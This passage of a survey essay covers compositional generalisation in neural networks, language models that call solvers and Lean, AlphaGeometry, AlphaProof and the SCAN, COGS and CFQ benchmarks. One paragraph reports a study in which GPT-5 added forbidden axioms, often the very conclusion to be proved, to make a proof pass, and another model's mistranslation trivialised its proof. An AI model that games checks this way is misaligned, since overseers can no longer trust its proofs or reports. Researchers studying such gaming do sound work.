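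These scores are similar partly by design, because Lake and Baroni replaced some of the right answers in training with typical human mistakes, at about the rate at which people make them. A symbolic model with the right grammar and the same error patterns predicted people's answers about as well as MLC did. Comparing MLC with ordinary training of the same kind of transformer is more informative. On the "jump" test, ordinary training left an error rate of 99 per cent, and a version of MLC that kept swapping the meanings of similar words reduced it to 0.2 per cent. But this version got everything wrong when the test required longer outputs or new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni concede that a network trained this way can handle a new episode only if it resembles the training episodes.

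### How far the skill extends

Lake and Baroni presented their results as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Woydt and colleagues re-examined the 200 episodes that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation. They found that 179 of these use a set of three operations that had already occurred together in training, if you ignore which word names which operation. A network could therefore do well on the validation episodes by recognising a familiar set and matching the words to it.

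Woydt and colleagues also ran the trained network ten times on every query. Its success rates on the three worst episodes were 41, 52 and 54 per cent. In the worst, one word meant "twice" and another meant "thrice". The word for "twice" appeared in only one example, where a colour followed by the words for "thrice" and then "twice" gave six circles. Other examples made the meaning of the word for "thrice" clear, so the remaining word had to double the row, but the network often tripled it instead.

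These results refute the claim that the method reliably produces systematic behaviour, even on languages like those the network has practised, but they don't show that the network only memorises. The figure of 179 means that the validation episodes are a weak test of new rule combinations, but it doesn't affect the comparison with people, which used a grammar kept out of training. The three low scores are the worst of 200, so they don't show how the network does on average. Woydt and colleagues also seem to have tested the version of the network that had learned to imitate human mistakes, which would explain some of the errors.

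Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, avoided that last problem by testing a version trained only on correct answers. They generated 100 new phrases from the grammar used in the human experiment and tested each with every assignment of words to colours. The network always got 51 of the phrases right and always got 25 wrong, and its success on the other 24 depended on the assignment. For one phrase, accuracy was 62 per cent when the new word meant green and 16 per cent when it meant yellow, whereas a rule with a variable would be equally accurate for every colour.

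The network also depended heavily on the lengths it was trained on. Its training operations produced two to eight circles, and it couldn't learn an operation that repeats a colour nine times, or one that "repeats" it once, which is just copying. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new networks without any operations of length four. These couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times, although their training included both shorter and longer repetitions. Nobody has given people the same tests, but it would be surprising if they had trouble with four after learning three and five.

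The argument holds in a more modest form. Practice at composition greatly improves composition, without any symbols in the design, but the improvement is patchy and mostly confined to the range of the practice, so the breadth of that practice is very important. Russin and colleagues suggest that training a language model on ordinary text is itself a kind of meta-learning. Documents constantly introduce names and terms that the model has to interpret from context, much as MLC's episodes do, and they cover far more kinds of structure than an artificial grammar. In 2023 this wasn't enough for GPT-4, which scored 58 per cent on Lake and Baroni's task, but it had no special practice and is now several generations old.

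### Many tasks from a few modules

MLC changes what a network practises. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, asked whether a standard network would learn to compose if it simply had enough tasks and enough neurons. They built families of tasks in which each task combines up to K modules from a stock of M. In the main family, a module is a grid of weights Θ for a small neural network. A task adds up the chosen grids, each multiplied by a strength z between 0.5 and 1, and applies the resulting network to an input x:

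f(x) = Ω ReLU(Σ zₖΘₖx),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and Ω is a final set of weights that all tasks share. With 16 modules there are 560 ways to choose three. Each module can have one of six strengths, so there are about 121,000 tasks that use exactly three modules.

The learner is a plain feedforward network with no modules of its own. It receives x and a description of the task, and must output f(x). Redhardt and colleagues trained it on some of the tasks and tested it on the rest, scoring it by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

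Performance on the held-out tasks improved as the number of training tasks grew. In large task families, the network could succeed even when training left out the great majority of tasks, and the number of training tasks it needed grew more slowly than the total. Larger networks also did better, even though they have more room to memorise. With 16 modules and up to three per task, R² reached 1.00 when the task description was a plain list of strengths or a sentence such as "use module A and module B", and 0.97 when it consisted only of examples of the task's inputs and outputs.

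Redhardt and colleagues explain this partly by the size of the solutions. They prove that a network can approximate every task in such a family to within an error of ε using on the order of

1/√ε + M

neurons. The first term is the cost of precision, and making the error a hundred times smaller makes this term ten times larger. The second grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Going from 16 modules to 32 doubles it, while the number of three-module tasks rises from about 121,000 to over a million. A network that memorised each task would have to grow with the number of tasks, so the general solution becomes far more economical as the family gets larger.

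The theorem proves that a compact solution exists, but not that training will find it. Marcus's example of copying binary digits shows that training can miss a solution that exists. Redhardt and colleagues point to earlier evidence that training tends to favour simple solutions, but they leave open when it is guaranteed to find this one.

Their experiments also show where training fails. The network can't learn a module that never appears in training, and it does badly if a module appears only rarely. A less obvious problem is that the modules may form separate groups that never mix. For example, suppose module A has the weights (1, −1), module C has either (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and Ω adds up the two results. For an input of 1, module C alone gives 1 in both cases, because ReLU removes the negative number. Together with A, it gives either 2 or 0. If training never combines C with anything from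 A's group, the data can't determine which version of C is correct, however many examples there are.

The set-up also makes learning easier for the network, because every training step uses fresh data and the description always contains enough information to identify the task. Redhardt and colleagues accept that built-in structure still affects how much data a learner needs. They found that transformers needed fewer training tasks than plain feedforward networks.

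### Variety matters more than quantity

"More data" in these experiments means more kinds of task. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated the variety of training data from its quantity. They trained image networks to recognise two properties at once, such as an object's colour and shape. If each property has n possible values, the combinations form an n by n grid. The networks train on k combinations for each value and are tested on the rest.

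With three values and two combinations per value, training covers six of the nine cells. The networks were almost perfect on those six, but accuracy often fell sharply on the other three. For coloured handwritten digits, digit-recognition accuracy dropped by about 78 per cent. In another experiment, Uselis and colleagues quadrupled the number of images without adding combinations, and accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60 to 80 per cent lower. That experiment had only one combination per value, so every red object might be a square and every square red. No learner could tell from such data which feature the word "red" refers to. This makes the test hard for any method, and more images of the same combinations can't supply the missing information.

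Adding combinations did help, and so did adding values. When training covered less than about a tenth of the grid, the networks relied on misleading features and did no better than chance on new combinations. With between a quarter and three-quarters of the grid, they reached 60 to 80 per cent. Above that, accuracy exceeded 90 per cent on most of the datasets, and the networks' internal representations had become close to additive:

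u(red, square) = u(red) + u(square).

The network represents each input as a list of numbers, u. New combinations are easier to handle if this representation is additive. For example, u for a blue circle must then equal u for a blue square plus u for a red circle minus u for a red square. Uselis and colleagues prove that if representations are exactly additive and the values are sufficiently distinct, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others correctly.

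For a grid of ten colours and ten shapes, that would be 20 combinations out of 100. The networks needed more than 75 per cent of the grid before additive representations emerged. As in the experiments of Qian and colleagues, finding the right structure takes far more data than using it. Uselis and colleagues also tested CLIP and DINO, two families of image models trained on very large collections. Their representations were partly additive. The best model exceeded 90 per cent on at least one property in every dataset, but results on other properties were much weaker. Large collections of images from the web leave most of the grid empty. In one set of 400 million images, most pairings of common nouns and adjectives never occurred.

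#### Tasks that chain their steps

The tasks so far combine parts that act side by side. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) studied chains of functions, where each function works on the output of the one before. They trained small transformers on some chains and tested them on others. "Direct" models learned only from the final answer, while "step-by-step" models also learned to write out the intermediate results.

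Pruthi and colleagues' results depended on whether a new sequence of functions had the same effect as one seen in training. Sorting the letters of a word and then keeping only the vowels, for example, gives the same result as keeping the vowels and then sorting them, so a network that has learned one sequence can already compute the other. To remove such equivalences, they used six random tables that each replace every letter with another. On unseen sequences of these tables, the direct models scored 0 per cent, even for sequences of two, while the step-by-step models were almost perfect. With a more varied set of functions, direct models scored about 4 per cent when no test sequence had the same effect as a training sequence, and about 70 per cent when all of them did.

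This is a serious problem for many earlier demonstrations of composition in end-to-end networks, because a test can contain new sequences but no new functions. It doesn't explain the results of Redhardt and colleagues, who required every task in a family to be a different function, although some of their tasks are very similar, as when one strength changes from 0.5 to 0.6. The difference probably comes from the chaining, because a direct model has to apply the second table to a result that appears in none of its training answers.

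The step-by-step models were still ordinary transformers, so their success supports the case for learning. But their training data marked where one step ended and the next began, and a person or program had to supply that structural information. The models also became less accurate when functions appeared in positions that were rare in the training data.

### Conditions that guarantee success

Several researchers have worked out when success on new combinations is certain. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, describe data as the result of processing each component separately and then putting the results together:

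f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)).

In their example, z₁ and z₂ specify the position, shape, size and colour of two small figures. The functions φ₁ and φ₂ draw one figure each, and C lays one drawing over the other. If a learner fits the training data perfectly, it will also be right about every new combination as long as, apart from some technical requirements,

- every setting of each component occurs somewhere in training;
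- the training examples vary enough to reveal each component's full effect, so that one figure doesn't always hide the same part of the other;
- the learner has the same division into components and the same C.

Wiedemer and colleagues compared a model with this structure to a monolithic network of similar size. In training, one figure varied freely while the other stayed at or near a fixed setting, so the models saw only a small part of the range of possible pairs. Both models fitted that part well. Over the full range, the structured model had an R² of 0.951 and the monolithic one −0.50, which is worse than always producing the average picture. Redhardt's feedforward networks succeeded without such structure, but they were trained on tasks spread across the whole family. Built-in structure thus seems to matter most when the training data cover only a small part of the possible combinations.

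These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and one variant of the structured model broke the second condition and generalised anyway. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition, with a computer-checked proof. The steps of the network's computation must correspond to the steps of a correct procedure for the task, and each intermediate result must have exactly one internal code, which no other result shares.

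Li's example has three inputs, each 0 or 1. The first step outputs 1 if the first two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The second step compares this result with the third input in the same way. Training covers every case except 100 and 110. If the network uses one internal code for "differ" and another for "match", the pairs 10 and 01 have the same code. The network must then treat 100 like 010, which is in the training data, and it correctly answers 1. It likewise treats 110 like 000. A network with a different code for each pair could also fit the training data perfectly, but that data includes the pair 10 only with a third input of 1, so it would not determine the network's answer for 100.

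The necessity half of Li's theorem assumes that a guarantee is possible only if the inputs to every step appeared in training. It also allows the network's own computation to count as the correct procedure. The theorem therefore implies that a network guaranteed to succeed must have such a structure by the end of training, but not that a designer has to install it.

### Parts that networks form for themselves

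There is a good deal of evidence that training produces such structure. Redhardt and colleagues trained a simple linear decoder to read the strengths of a task's modules from their networks' internal activity. In networks that generalised well, the decoder's R² on held-out tasks was between 0.90 and 0.99. The most striking case is a network that learned about each task only from examples. The same kind of decoder recovered nothing useful from the examples themselves, so the network had extracted the modules on its own.

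The decoder was more accurate on networks that generalised better. In networks that failed to generalise, the deeper layers had lost information about the modules even when the input listed them explicitly. The pattern was weaker in four image generators tested on scenes such as a panda that has melons for eyes and wears a Hawaiian shirt. They tended to draw a kind of scene correctly more often if the decoder could recover its parts.

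Some of this follows from the network's success alone. Redhardt and colleagues prove that if a network solves nearly all tasks, and the tasks differ enough, then it must be possible to recover the modules from the information the network has. The theory doesn't imply that such a simple decoder would be enough. A successful decoder also shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

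*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) came closer to testing cause and effect. An and Du measured how well a network's internal representation of "jump twice" can be predicted from those of "jump" and "twice". When they added meaningless words to the training data of small transformers, this measure accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy on new commands. Training the networks to score better on the measure also produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy. However, An and Du define a phrase's representation as the average of its words' representations, so some of the predictability follows from the definition.

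Other researchers have looked for the parts directly. Redhardt and colleagues cite work by Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, who found that monolithic networks can develop modular subnetworks, groups of weights that each handle part of a task. Woydt and colleagues point to circuits inside language models that behave like symbolic operations. One circuit in GPT-2, a small early language model, helps complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". It detects which name has occurred twice, suppresses that name and copies the other one. Like the copying mechanism that Russin and colleagues describe, it works for many different names, as a variable would.

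### Learned structure and the case for symbols

Both sides can cite these findings as support. Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect a network that works to contain something like variables. Woydt and colleagues consider symbolic representations essential for applying rules consistently, and think hybrid systems are especially promising. Redhardt and colleagues, however, conclude that their results challenge the view that designers need to build in stronger structure.

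These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. A system that composes reliably probably does have to represent the parts separately in some way, given Li's theorem and the link between decoding and success. But people don't always have to build that structure in, since standard networks have developed it through training alone.

The learned parts are also probably not symbols in the full sense. Additive representations blend the parts into one list of numbers, much as Smolensky's grids do, and they are usually only approximately additive. A symbolic engine treats every colour identically because its rule never refers to a particular one. Lake and Baroni's network did much worse with yellow than with green, as one might expect if its variables are only approximate. This difference matters more to an engineer than the philosophical question of whether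 the parts are symbols, because a rule that holds for most colours may still fail for another.

End-to-end training often puts the designer's knowledge into the data instead of the network. Lake and Baroni wrote a program that generates grammars, Redhardt and colleagues knew the modules and could ensure that training mixed them, and Pruthi's step-by-step models learned from labelled intermediate results. In each case, someone who knew the rules well enough to generate the training data could have written a program to solve the task. These experiments show that networks can learn to compose, but they don't test problems where learning is the only option.

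Wiedemer and colleagues assume that the learner already knows how the components fit together, and acknowledge that nobody can specify this in advance for language. However, people have already produced an enormous amount of varied text without having to design it to teach composition. If that text covers enough combinations of components, a language model can learn to compose without anyone first identifying the components.

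## Language models that call symbolic engines

A language model that has learned to combine familiar parts can still make mistakes in a long deduction. A middle position between the two sides keeps the network end to end, with no built-in rules or modules, and lets it write formal statements or code for a symbolic engine to run. The network handles the ambiguity of ordinary language, and the engine works out exactly what follows from what the network wrote. The engine can process new combinations reliably, so getting the right answer depends largely on whether the model writes the correct statements or code.

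### Translate, solve, repair

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) set out the basic pattern in *Logic-LM*. One of their test problems is about a golf tournament with five players.

- Dan came second.
- Amy did worse than Eve.
- Dan did better than Eve.
- Amy did better than Eli.

The question is who finished third. The language model first translates the problem. Each player becomes a number from 1 (first place) to 5 (last), no two numbers can be equal, and the four statements become

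Dan = 2, Amy > Eve, Dan < Eve, Amy < Eli.

A constraint solver then looks for positions that satisfy the constraints, which put Dan, Eve, Amy and Eli in that order. Since Dan is second, Eve must be third, Amy fourth and Eli fifth, which leaves first place for Rob. A final step turns the result back into words.

The solver can't run a translation that breaks its grammar. Suppose the language model doesn't declare Rob as a variable but includes Rob in the rule that all the numbers differ. The solver returns an error message about the undefined name. Logic-LM sends this message and the faulty translation back to the language model, which writes a revised version. This repeats until a version runs or Logic-LM reaches a limit on attempts. If no version runs, Logic-LM uses the language model's own step-by-step reasoning instead.

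With GPT-4, adding the solver raised accuracy on ordering puzzles like this one from 75 per cent, for step-by-step reasoning alone, to 88 per cent. On another set of problems, the solver's advantage grew with the number of deductive steps. But on simple chains of deduction that GPT-4 could already follow, the solver lowered accuracy from 99 per cent to 83 per cent.

Newer models need less help with problems of this size. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate version on logic questions from the US law school admission test. A solver raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 83 to 94 per cent, but Kimi-K2.5 scored about 96 per cent without a solver and 95 per cent with one.

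### The right answer to the wrong question

GPT-4 mistranslated the golf puzzle. It wrote "Dan > Eve", which puts Dan below Eve. Eve must then have finished first, and three arrangements fit the remaining constraints. Amy is third in two of them and Rob is third in the other. The solver worked correctly, but the mistranslated constraint ruled out the correct answer. The solver returned no error message because "Dan > Eve" is grammatical.

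Repairing translations based on error messages has limited value. When Ni and colleagues gave GPT-4o one attempt at each law school question, 88 per cent of its translations ran and 36 per cent of its answers were right. Two rounds of repair raised these figures to 97 and 46 per cent. With a third round, slightly more translations ran, but accuracy fell back to 37 per cent.

Their own method translates each question 20 times, discards any translation for which the solver finds no acceptable answer or more than one, and takes a vote among the rest. Discarding these translations raised GPT-4's accuracy from 45 to 78 per cent. This check would have caught the error in the golf puzzle, because the wrong constraint leaves nobody certain to be third. But it would have missed a translation that swapped Amy and Eve throughout, because the solver would have found a single arrangement, with Amy in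 third place. The method also relies on exactly one option being right, which is true of exams but not of most practical questions.

Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* that most researchers judge translations by whether the solver reaches the right conclusion, but that a solver can reach it even from incorrect formulas. A formula also doesn't determine what its symbols mean. For example, Cube(A) could mean "A is a cube" or "A is a room".

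A faithful translation can also be too coarse. "Every student passed some exam" could become a formula in which each student has the single property PassedSomeExam. That may be fine for one sentence, but if the next sentence is about a particular exam, the solver can't connect the two.

### How often translations go wrong

The most careful measurements use Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose proof checker verifies every step of a proof. Code that compiles in Lean is well formed, but it may not express what the user meant.

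Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, asked AI systems to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They built an agent on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and read its error messages. Its translations compiled for 87.2 per cent of the statements, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7 per cent as faithful. Human reviewers checked every compiling translation the judges had rejected and confirmed 54 errors, or 27 per cent of the compiling translations. Most of the tools' effect on the compilation rate came from Lean's error messages, but nearly half of the gain consisted of translations that failed the faithfulness check.

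Models released since then make far fewer errors. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, 83 per cent of statements passed for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-5.2 with one attempt and no tools. A follow-up review of the 54 translations that compiled but were rejected by the judge found only four translation errors. Most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes. Language models also carried out this review, including Claude Opus 5.5, which was therefore partly reviewing its own translations. But Zhang and colleagues had first tested the review procedure against human verdicts, and the improvement is too large for lenient marking to explain.

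Geometry is harder to translate because its problems leave so much unstated. *MechGeo* (2026) describes a system that translates geometry problems into Lean and then tries to prove or refute them. Three experts examined 200 translations by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged 157 of them faithful, but the system found counterexamples to 22 of those 157. The missing assumptions are often ones that a person wouldn't think to mention. In one olympiad problem about a parallelogram ABCD, the translation didn't require A, B and C to form a triangle, so the theorem failed when all four points lay on one line. The system also proved 17 of the 43 statements that the experts had judged unfaithful, which means Lean certified valid proofs of what were probably the wrong theorems.

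A model under pressure to produce a proof might mistranslate a problem to make it easier. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems in ordinary English. It found no sign of systematic cheating when the models wrote the translation and the proof together. The models usually reported that they couldn't find a proof, and when they were free to choose their answer, 94 to 98 per cent of their definite answers were right.

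The results were worse when the researchers fixed the translation first and then asked for a proof. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, despite being told not to change the translation. In more than half of these runs, the added axiom was the conclusion it was supposed to prove. A program can catch this by comparing the translation before and after the proof. DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed a fixed translation, but some of its translations were wrong from the start. For example, one premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. DeepSeek-R1 translated this as winning the most medals at the last Olympics, which was the conclusion, so the proof was trivial. The AI judge that Kim and colleagues used to detect errors missed this error.

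*Know Your Limits* (2026) reports that language models translating legal texts added obligations and assumptions about harm that had no basis in the source. A solver processes these invented obligations in the same way as real ones.

### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

In Logic-LM the engine does its work after the model has finished. Google DeepMind's mathematical systems involve the engine much more closely.

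AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, divides the work between a language model and a deduction engine. The engine starts from the facts in a geometry problem and derives everything it can using fixed rules. If this doesn't produce the required conclusion, the language model proposes an addition to the diagram, such as a new point, and the engine runs again.

Suppose the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle with AB = AC. The engine cannot proceed because it has only one triangle to work with. The language model suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then show that triangles ABD and ACD are congruent, because AB = AC, BD = CD and AD is shared, so the angles at B and C are equal. The engine guarantees that each step of this proof is valid.

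The engine also produced the training data. It derived facts from random diagrams and traced which parts of the diagram each fact depended on. If a proof needed a point that the finished theorem didn't mention, that point became an example of a useful construction. This gave the model about 100 million theorems to learn from, without any human proofs. On 30 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the engine solved 14 by itself and 25 with the model.

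AlphaGeometry still needs a correct formal statement of the problem. In an example from *NL2AGBench* (2026), a language model defined a triangle with its right angle at A, then set the goal of proving that AB is perpendicular to BC, which would put the right angle at B. The syntax is valid but the goal is false, and AlphaGeometry keeps searching until it freezes instead of reporting the error.

AlphaProof covers other kinds of mathematics and learns from Lean's feedback. Its network proposes the next step of a proof, and Lean checks the step and returns what remains to be proved. A search follows the most promising sequences of steps. When a sequence completes a proof, reinforcement learning makes the network more likely to choose similar steps. Because Lean checks every proof, the system can practise on millions of problems without human solutions. Translation errors matter less during practice,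 because the system can still try to prove or disprove a statement that misrepresents its source.

AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 IMO. They scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into formal language for them, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have nine hours in total.

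A year later, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points and reached gold-medal level. They read the problems in English and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose within the contest's time limit. They did this without a proof checker, so one was no longer necessary for finding proofs at this level. Harmonic's Aristotle, a system built around Lean, also solved five of the six problems that year, and machine checking guaranteed that its proofs were correct.

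### What the engine contributed

In mathematics, a symbolic engine can guide the search for a proof, provide feedback during training, or check an existing proof. A result is much better evidence for neuro-symbolic methods if the engine helped to find it.

| System | Result | Part played by the symbolic engine |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 25 of 30 past olympiad geometry problems | Created the training data and carried out the deductions |
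| AlphaProof | Three problems at the 2024 IMO | Gave feedback in training and checked each step of the search |
| Language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO | None during the contest |
| Aristotle | Five of six problems at the 2025 IMO | Took part in the search and checked the proofs |
| MechGeo | 43 past IMO geometry problems and one from 2026 | Did algebra and found counterexamples during the search, and checked the proofs |

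Marra and colleagues report that solvers and proof checkers already help supervise frontier models, which also call them as tools. A network that used no engine during the contest and wrote its proofs in prose may therefore have gained some of its skill from symbolic feedback in training.

MechGeo provides the clearest recent evidence about the search itself. A language model plans the proof and breaks it into smaller goals, computer algebra programs solve the resulting equations, and Lean verifies the result. For one problem from the 2008 IMO, the planning replaced a system of 16 equations in 22 variables with several smaller systems of at most ten variables each. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the language model, the full version of MechGeo proved 73 of 231 statements. It proved 29 without the computer algebra programs, and 19 without either those programs or the tools for turning geometry into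 algebra.

The choice of network mattered even more. Replacing DeepSeek-V4-Pro with GPT-5.6-Sol and changing nothing else raised the total from 73 to 175. Most of the remaining statements were false as translated. The tests without algebra tools used only DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so they don't show how much the stronger model needs those tools.

With GPT-5.6-Sol as the prover, MechGeo proved the initial translations of 29 of 43 past IMO geometry problems and found counterexamples to the other 14. After experts repaired those 14 translations, it proved them too. For Problem 2 of the 2026 IMO, it went from the English statement to a verified proof without human repair.

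The same distinction applies to the open research problems that AI systems have begun to solve. In March 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Knuth calls this a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction" and credits the model, but does not mention a solver or proof checker. As it stands, this is evidence about what a language model can do rather than about neuro-symbolic methods.

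A formal proof produced only after the solution was complete would show that the theorem is true, but not how the solution was found. Lean accepts any valid proof, whether it came from a person, a language model writing prose, or a search that called Lean at every step. Judging what made the discovery possible requires a record of the search and training or, better, a comparison with the same model working without the engine.

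### The dispute over credit

In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Gary Marcus (2024) treated Google DeepMind's results as vindication and used them to argue for combining neural networks with symbols. He also predicted that generative AI would "soon flame out". Within a year, generative models had beaten AlphaProof's olympiad score without using a proof checker in the contest.

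The label "neuro-symbolic" is fair for AlphaGeometry, and Belle and Marcus point out that Google DeepMind uses it. They extend the label to language models that run code, and complain that developers don't always acknowledge the help from running code, which leads people to overestimate how well the networks reason on their own. But they concede that it's debatable whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver.

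In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus argues that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is better because it is neuro-symbolic, not because of scaling. He cites leaked source code, which showed that its central component contains a large set of if-then rules with 486 branch points.

The leaked code doesn't support that conclusion. Nearly all software contains if-then rules, so by this standard almost any product built around a neural network would be neuro-symbolic. Finding out what made Claude Code better would require running the same rules with a weaker model, and the same model with simpler rules. Marcus has a stronger case when an agent runs its code and uses the results to decide what to do next. The interpreter then performs exact computation that affects the outcome, which comes close to meeting the definition Mättas and colleagues proposed.

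The other side regards the symbols as tools and credits the network with the reasoning. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, Richard Sutton says that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". The article also quotes Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, calling neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling thinks the whole argument is a distraction and is happy to use anything that improves a robot.

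Sutton objects to hand-crafted knowledge, such as the rules in DeepProbLog and the functions in NS-VQA. His objection applies much less to a model that writes its own program for a general-purpose interpreter. Nobody wrote the golf constraints in advance, and the solver contains no knowledge about golf. LeCun's objection doesn't fit these systems well either, since AlphaProof's network learned from the proof checker by reinforcement learning.

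The success of tool use also counts against the original argument for built-in symbols, which was that a network can't compose without them. To translate a new puzzle, the language model has to work out how familiar words combine in a sentence it has never seen, and then express the result in a formal language. That is compositional generalisation, and an ordinary network does it before the engine starts. If networks couldn't do this at all, Logic-LM would fail at the first step. These systems do support the weaker claim that symbolic engines are useful, because the engine carries out long deductions and calculations exactly.

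### Symbols as an interface

Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, offers a different reason to keep symbols. People have limited memory and attention, so they will need symbols to tell AI systems what to do and to check whether they have done it. On Sun's account, explicit reasoning makes up for what every model of the world leaves out, so networks should need less of it as they learn richer models.

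Sun illustrates this with a road junction. A traffic light reduces a complicated scene to one of three signals because a human driver can't track every vehicle. Self-driving cars that share detailed information might not need the light to decide when to cross. Pedestrians would still need it, as would engineers and regulators who have to state and enforce the rules. The light would then be an interface between the cars and the people around them. Similarly, Sun expects formal specifications and verification to matter more as AI systems become more capable, even if the systems don't reason in those terms internally.

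Sun presents no experiments, but some evidence fits the theory. Kimi-K2.5 gained nothing from a solver on questions where weaker models gained a lot. The theory is less convincing about why reasoning is necessary. A Sudoku grid contains all the information needed to solve it, but finding the solution still takes work. Marra and colleagues note that solvers can handle logical problems with millions of variables, far more than any person could. A richer model of the world wouldn't remove the need for that kind of search, though a network might learn to do more of it.

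The interface also works only if people can tell what a formal statement means. The three experts who checked MechGeo's translations approved 22 that turned out to be false, and an automated search for counterexamples found these errors. A regulator who reads a specification is in much the same position as those experts. A counterexample, such as a parallelogram squashed flat, is also much easier to understand than a page of Lean, so engines may be as useful for testing specifications as for enforcing them.

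## Whether end-to-end networks still fail on new combinations

End-to-end networks don't always fail on new combinations, since language models can translate new puzzles into formulas. Most evidence of failure comes from three benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) published between 2017 and 2020. Small networks scored very poorly on all three. Scores are now much higher, partly because networks and training improved and partly because researchers found faults in the tests.

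### What SCAN, COGS and CFQ hold out

The "jump twice" test uses a set of commands called SCAN. Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, on both the "jump" test and the split by length. The test commands in the length split include "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", which takes 25 actions.

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, used a larger fragment of English. The learner translates each sentence into a logical formula. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the right answer is

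```
*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)
```

The asterisk stands for "the", and the numbers are word positions, counting from 0. The hedgehog (word 1) eats (word 2) the cake (word 4). The training data have 21 kinds of gap. In one, the learner sees "hedgehog" in a single training sentence before meeting it as an object. In another, "shattered" occurs in training only in sentences like "The glass shattered", but the test includes "Liam shattered the jigsaw". Training sentences also nest clauses at most two deep, while test sentences nest them three to twelve deep.

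Keysers and colleagues devised their divergence measure for CFQ, a collection of questions about films. The learner translates a question such as "Which costume designer of E.T. married Mannequin's cinematographer?" into a database query. The parts being recombined are grammar rules, and the hardest train-test splits have the highest compound divergence.

| Test | What training leaves out | Familiar kinds of item | Held-out items |
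|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | Compound commands with "jump" | 99.8% | 1.2% |
| SCAN, length | Commands that need more than 22 actions | 99.8% | 20.8% |
| COGS | 21 uses of words or structures | 96–99% | 16–35% |
| CFQ | Combinations of rules | over 98% | under 20% |

The SCAN figures are for the best network on each test. The CFQ figures are for a transformer trained on about 100,000 questions and come from *-CFQ* (Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues, 2020).

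Lake and Baroni's networks failed more on some new combinations than on others. With "turn left" held out instead of "jump", the best network scored 90.3 per cent. The action for turning left still occurred in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had been trained on sequences that included it. Adding compound commands with "jump" to the training data also raised accuracy gradually, to 38 per cent with eight different commands and 88 per cent with 32.

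Oddly, one network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Lake and Baroni also found the problem in translation between natural languages. They taught an English–French translation network the invented adjective "daxy" in the sentence "I am daxy", and it then correctly translated only one of eight new sentences such as "he is not daxy". It got all eight right with "tired", which it had seen in 80 different constructions.

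### Better designs and more varied data

Changing the network's design improved results on SCAN. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a recurrent network that did substantially better than other recurrent networks by keeping syntax and semantics separate. Convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, also did better than recurrent ones. But Hupkes and colleagues note that the convolutional networks' errors followed no pattern, which suggests that these networks hadn't fully learned any of the rules.

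Networks made less progress on CFQ. Tsarkov and colleagues report that accuracy still fell as compound divergence rose, even for networks designed to generalise compositionally and for T5, a transformer Google had pretrained on a large body of text. They also trained transformers on up to nearly 900,000 questions. More data kept reducing errors, but even at a modest divergence of 0.2 the error rate was about ten times that on a random split. They held network size and the amount of computation fixed, so larger networks might have gained more.

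Variety had a much bigger effect. When Patel and colleagues added more verbs to SCAN in 2022, transformers became almost perfect on the "jump" test. Moisio and colleagues asked whether more variety would also work for sentence structure, using the COGS case in which phrases like "the cake on the plate" move from object to subject.

Moisio and colleagues base their explanation on type diversity, their term for the number of different ways to build a phrase of a given type. COGS has about 400 nouns, so a learner gets plenty of evidence that nouns are interchangeable. But it has only three ways to build a noun phrase (a name, a simple phrase such as "a cat", and a noun with a prepositional phrase), so the learner gets very little evidence that whole noun phrases are interchangeable. The researchers added further constructions one at a time, without showing the network the held-out case.

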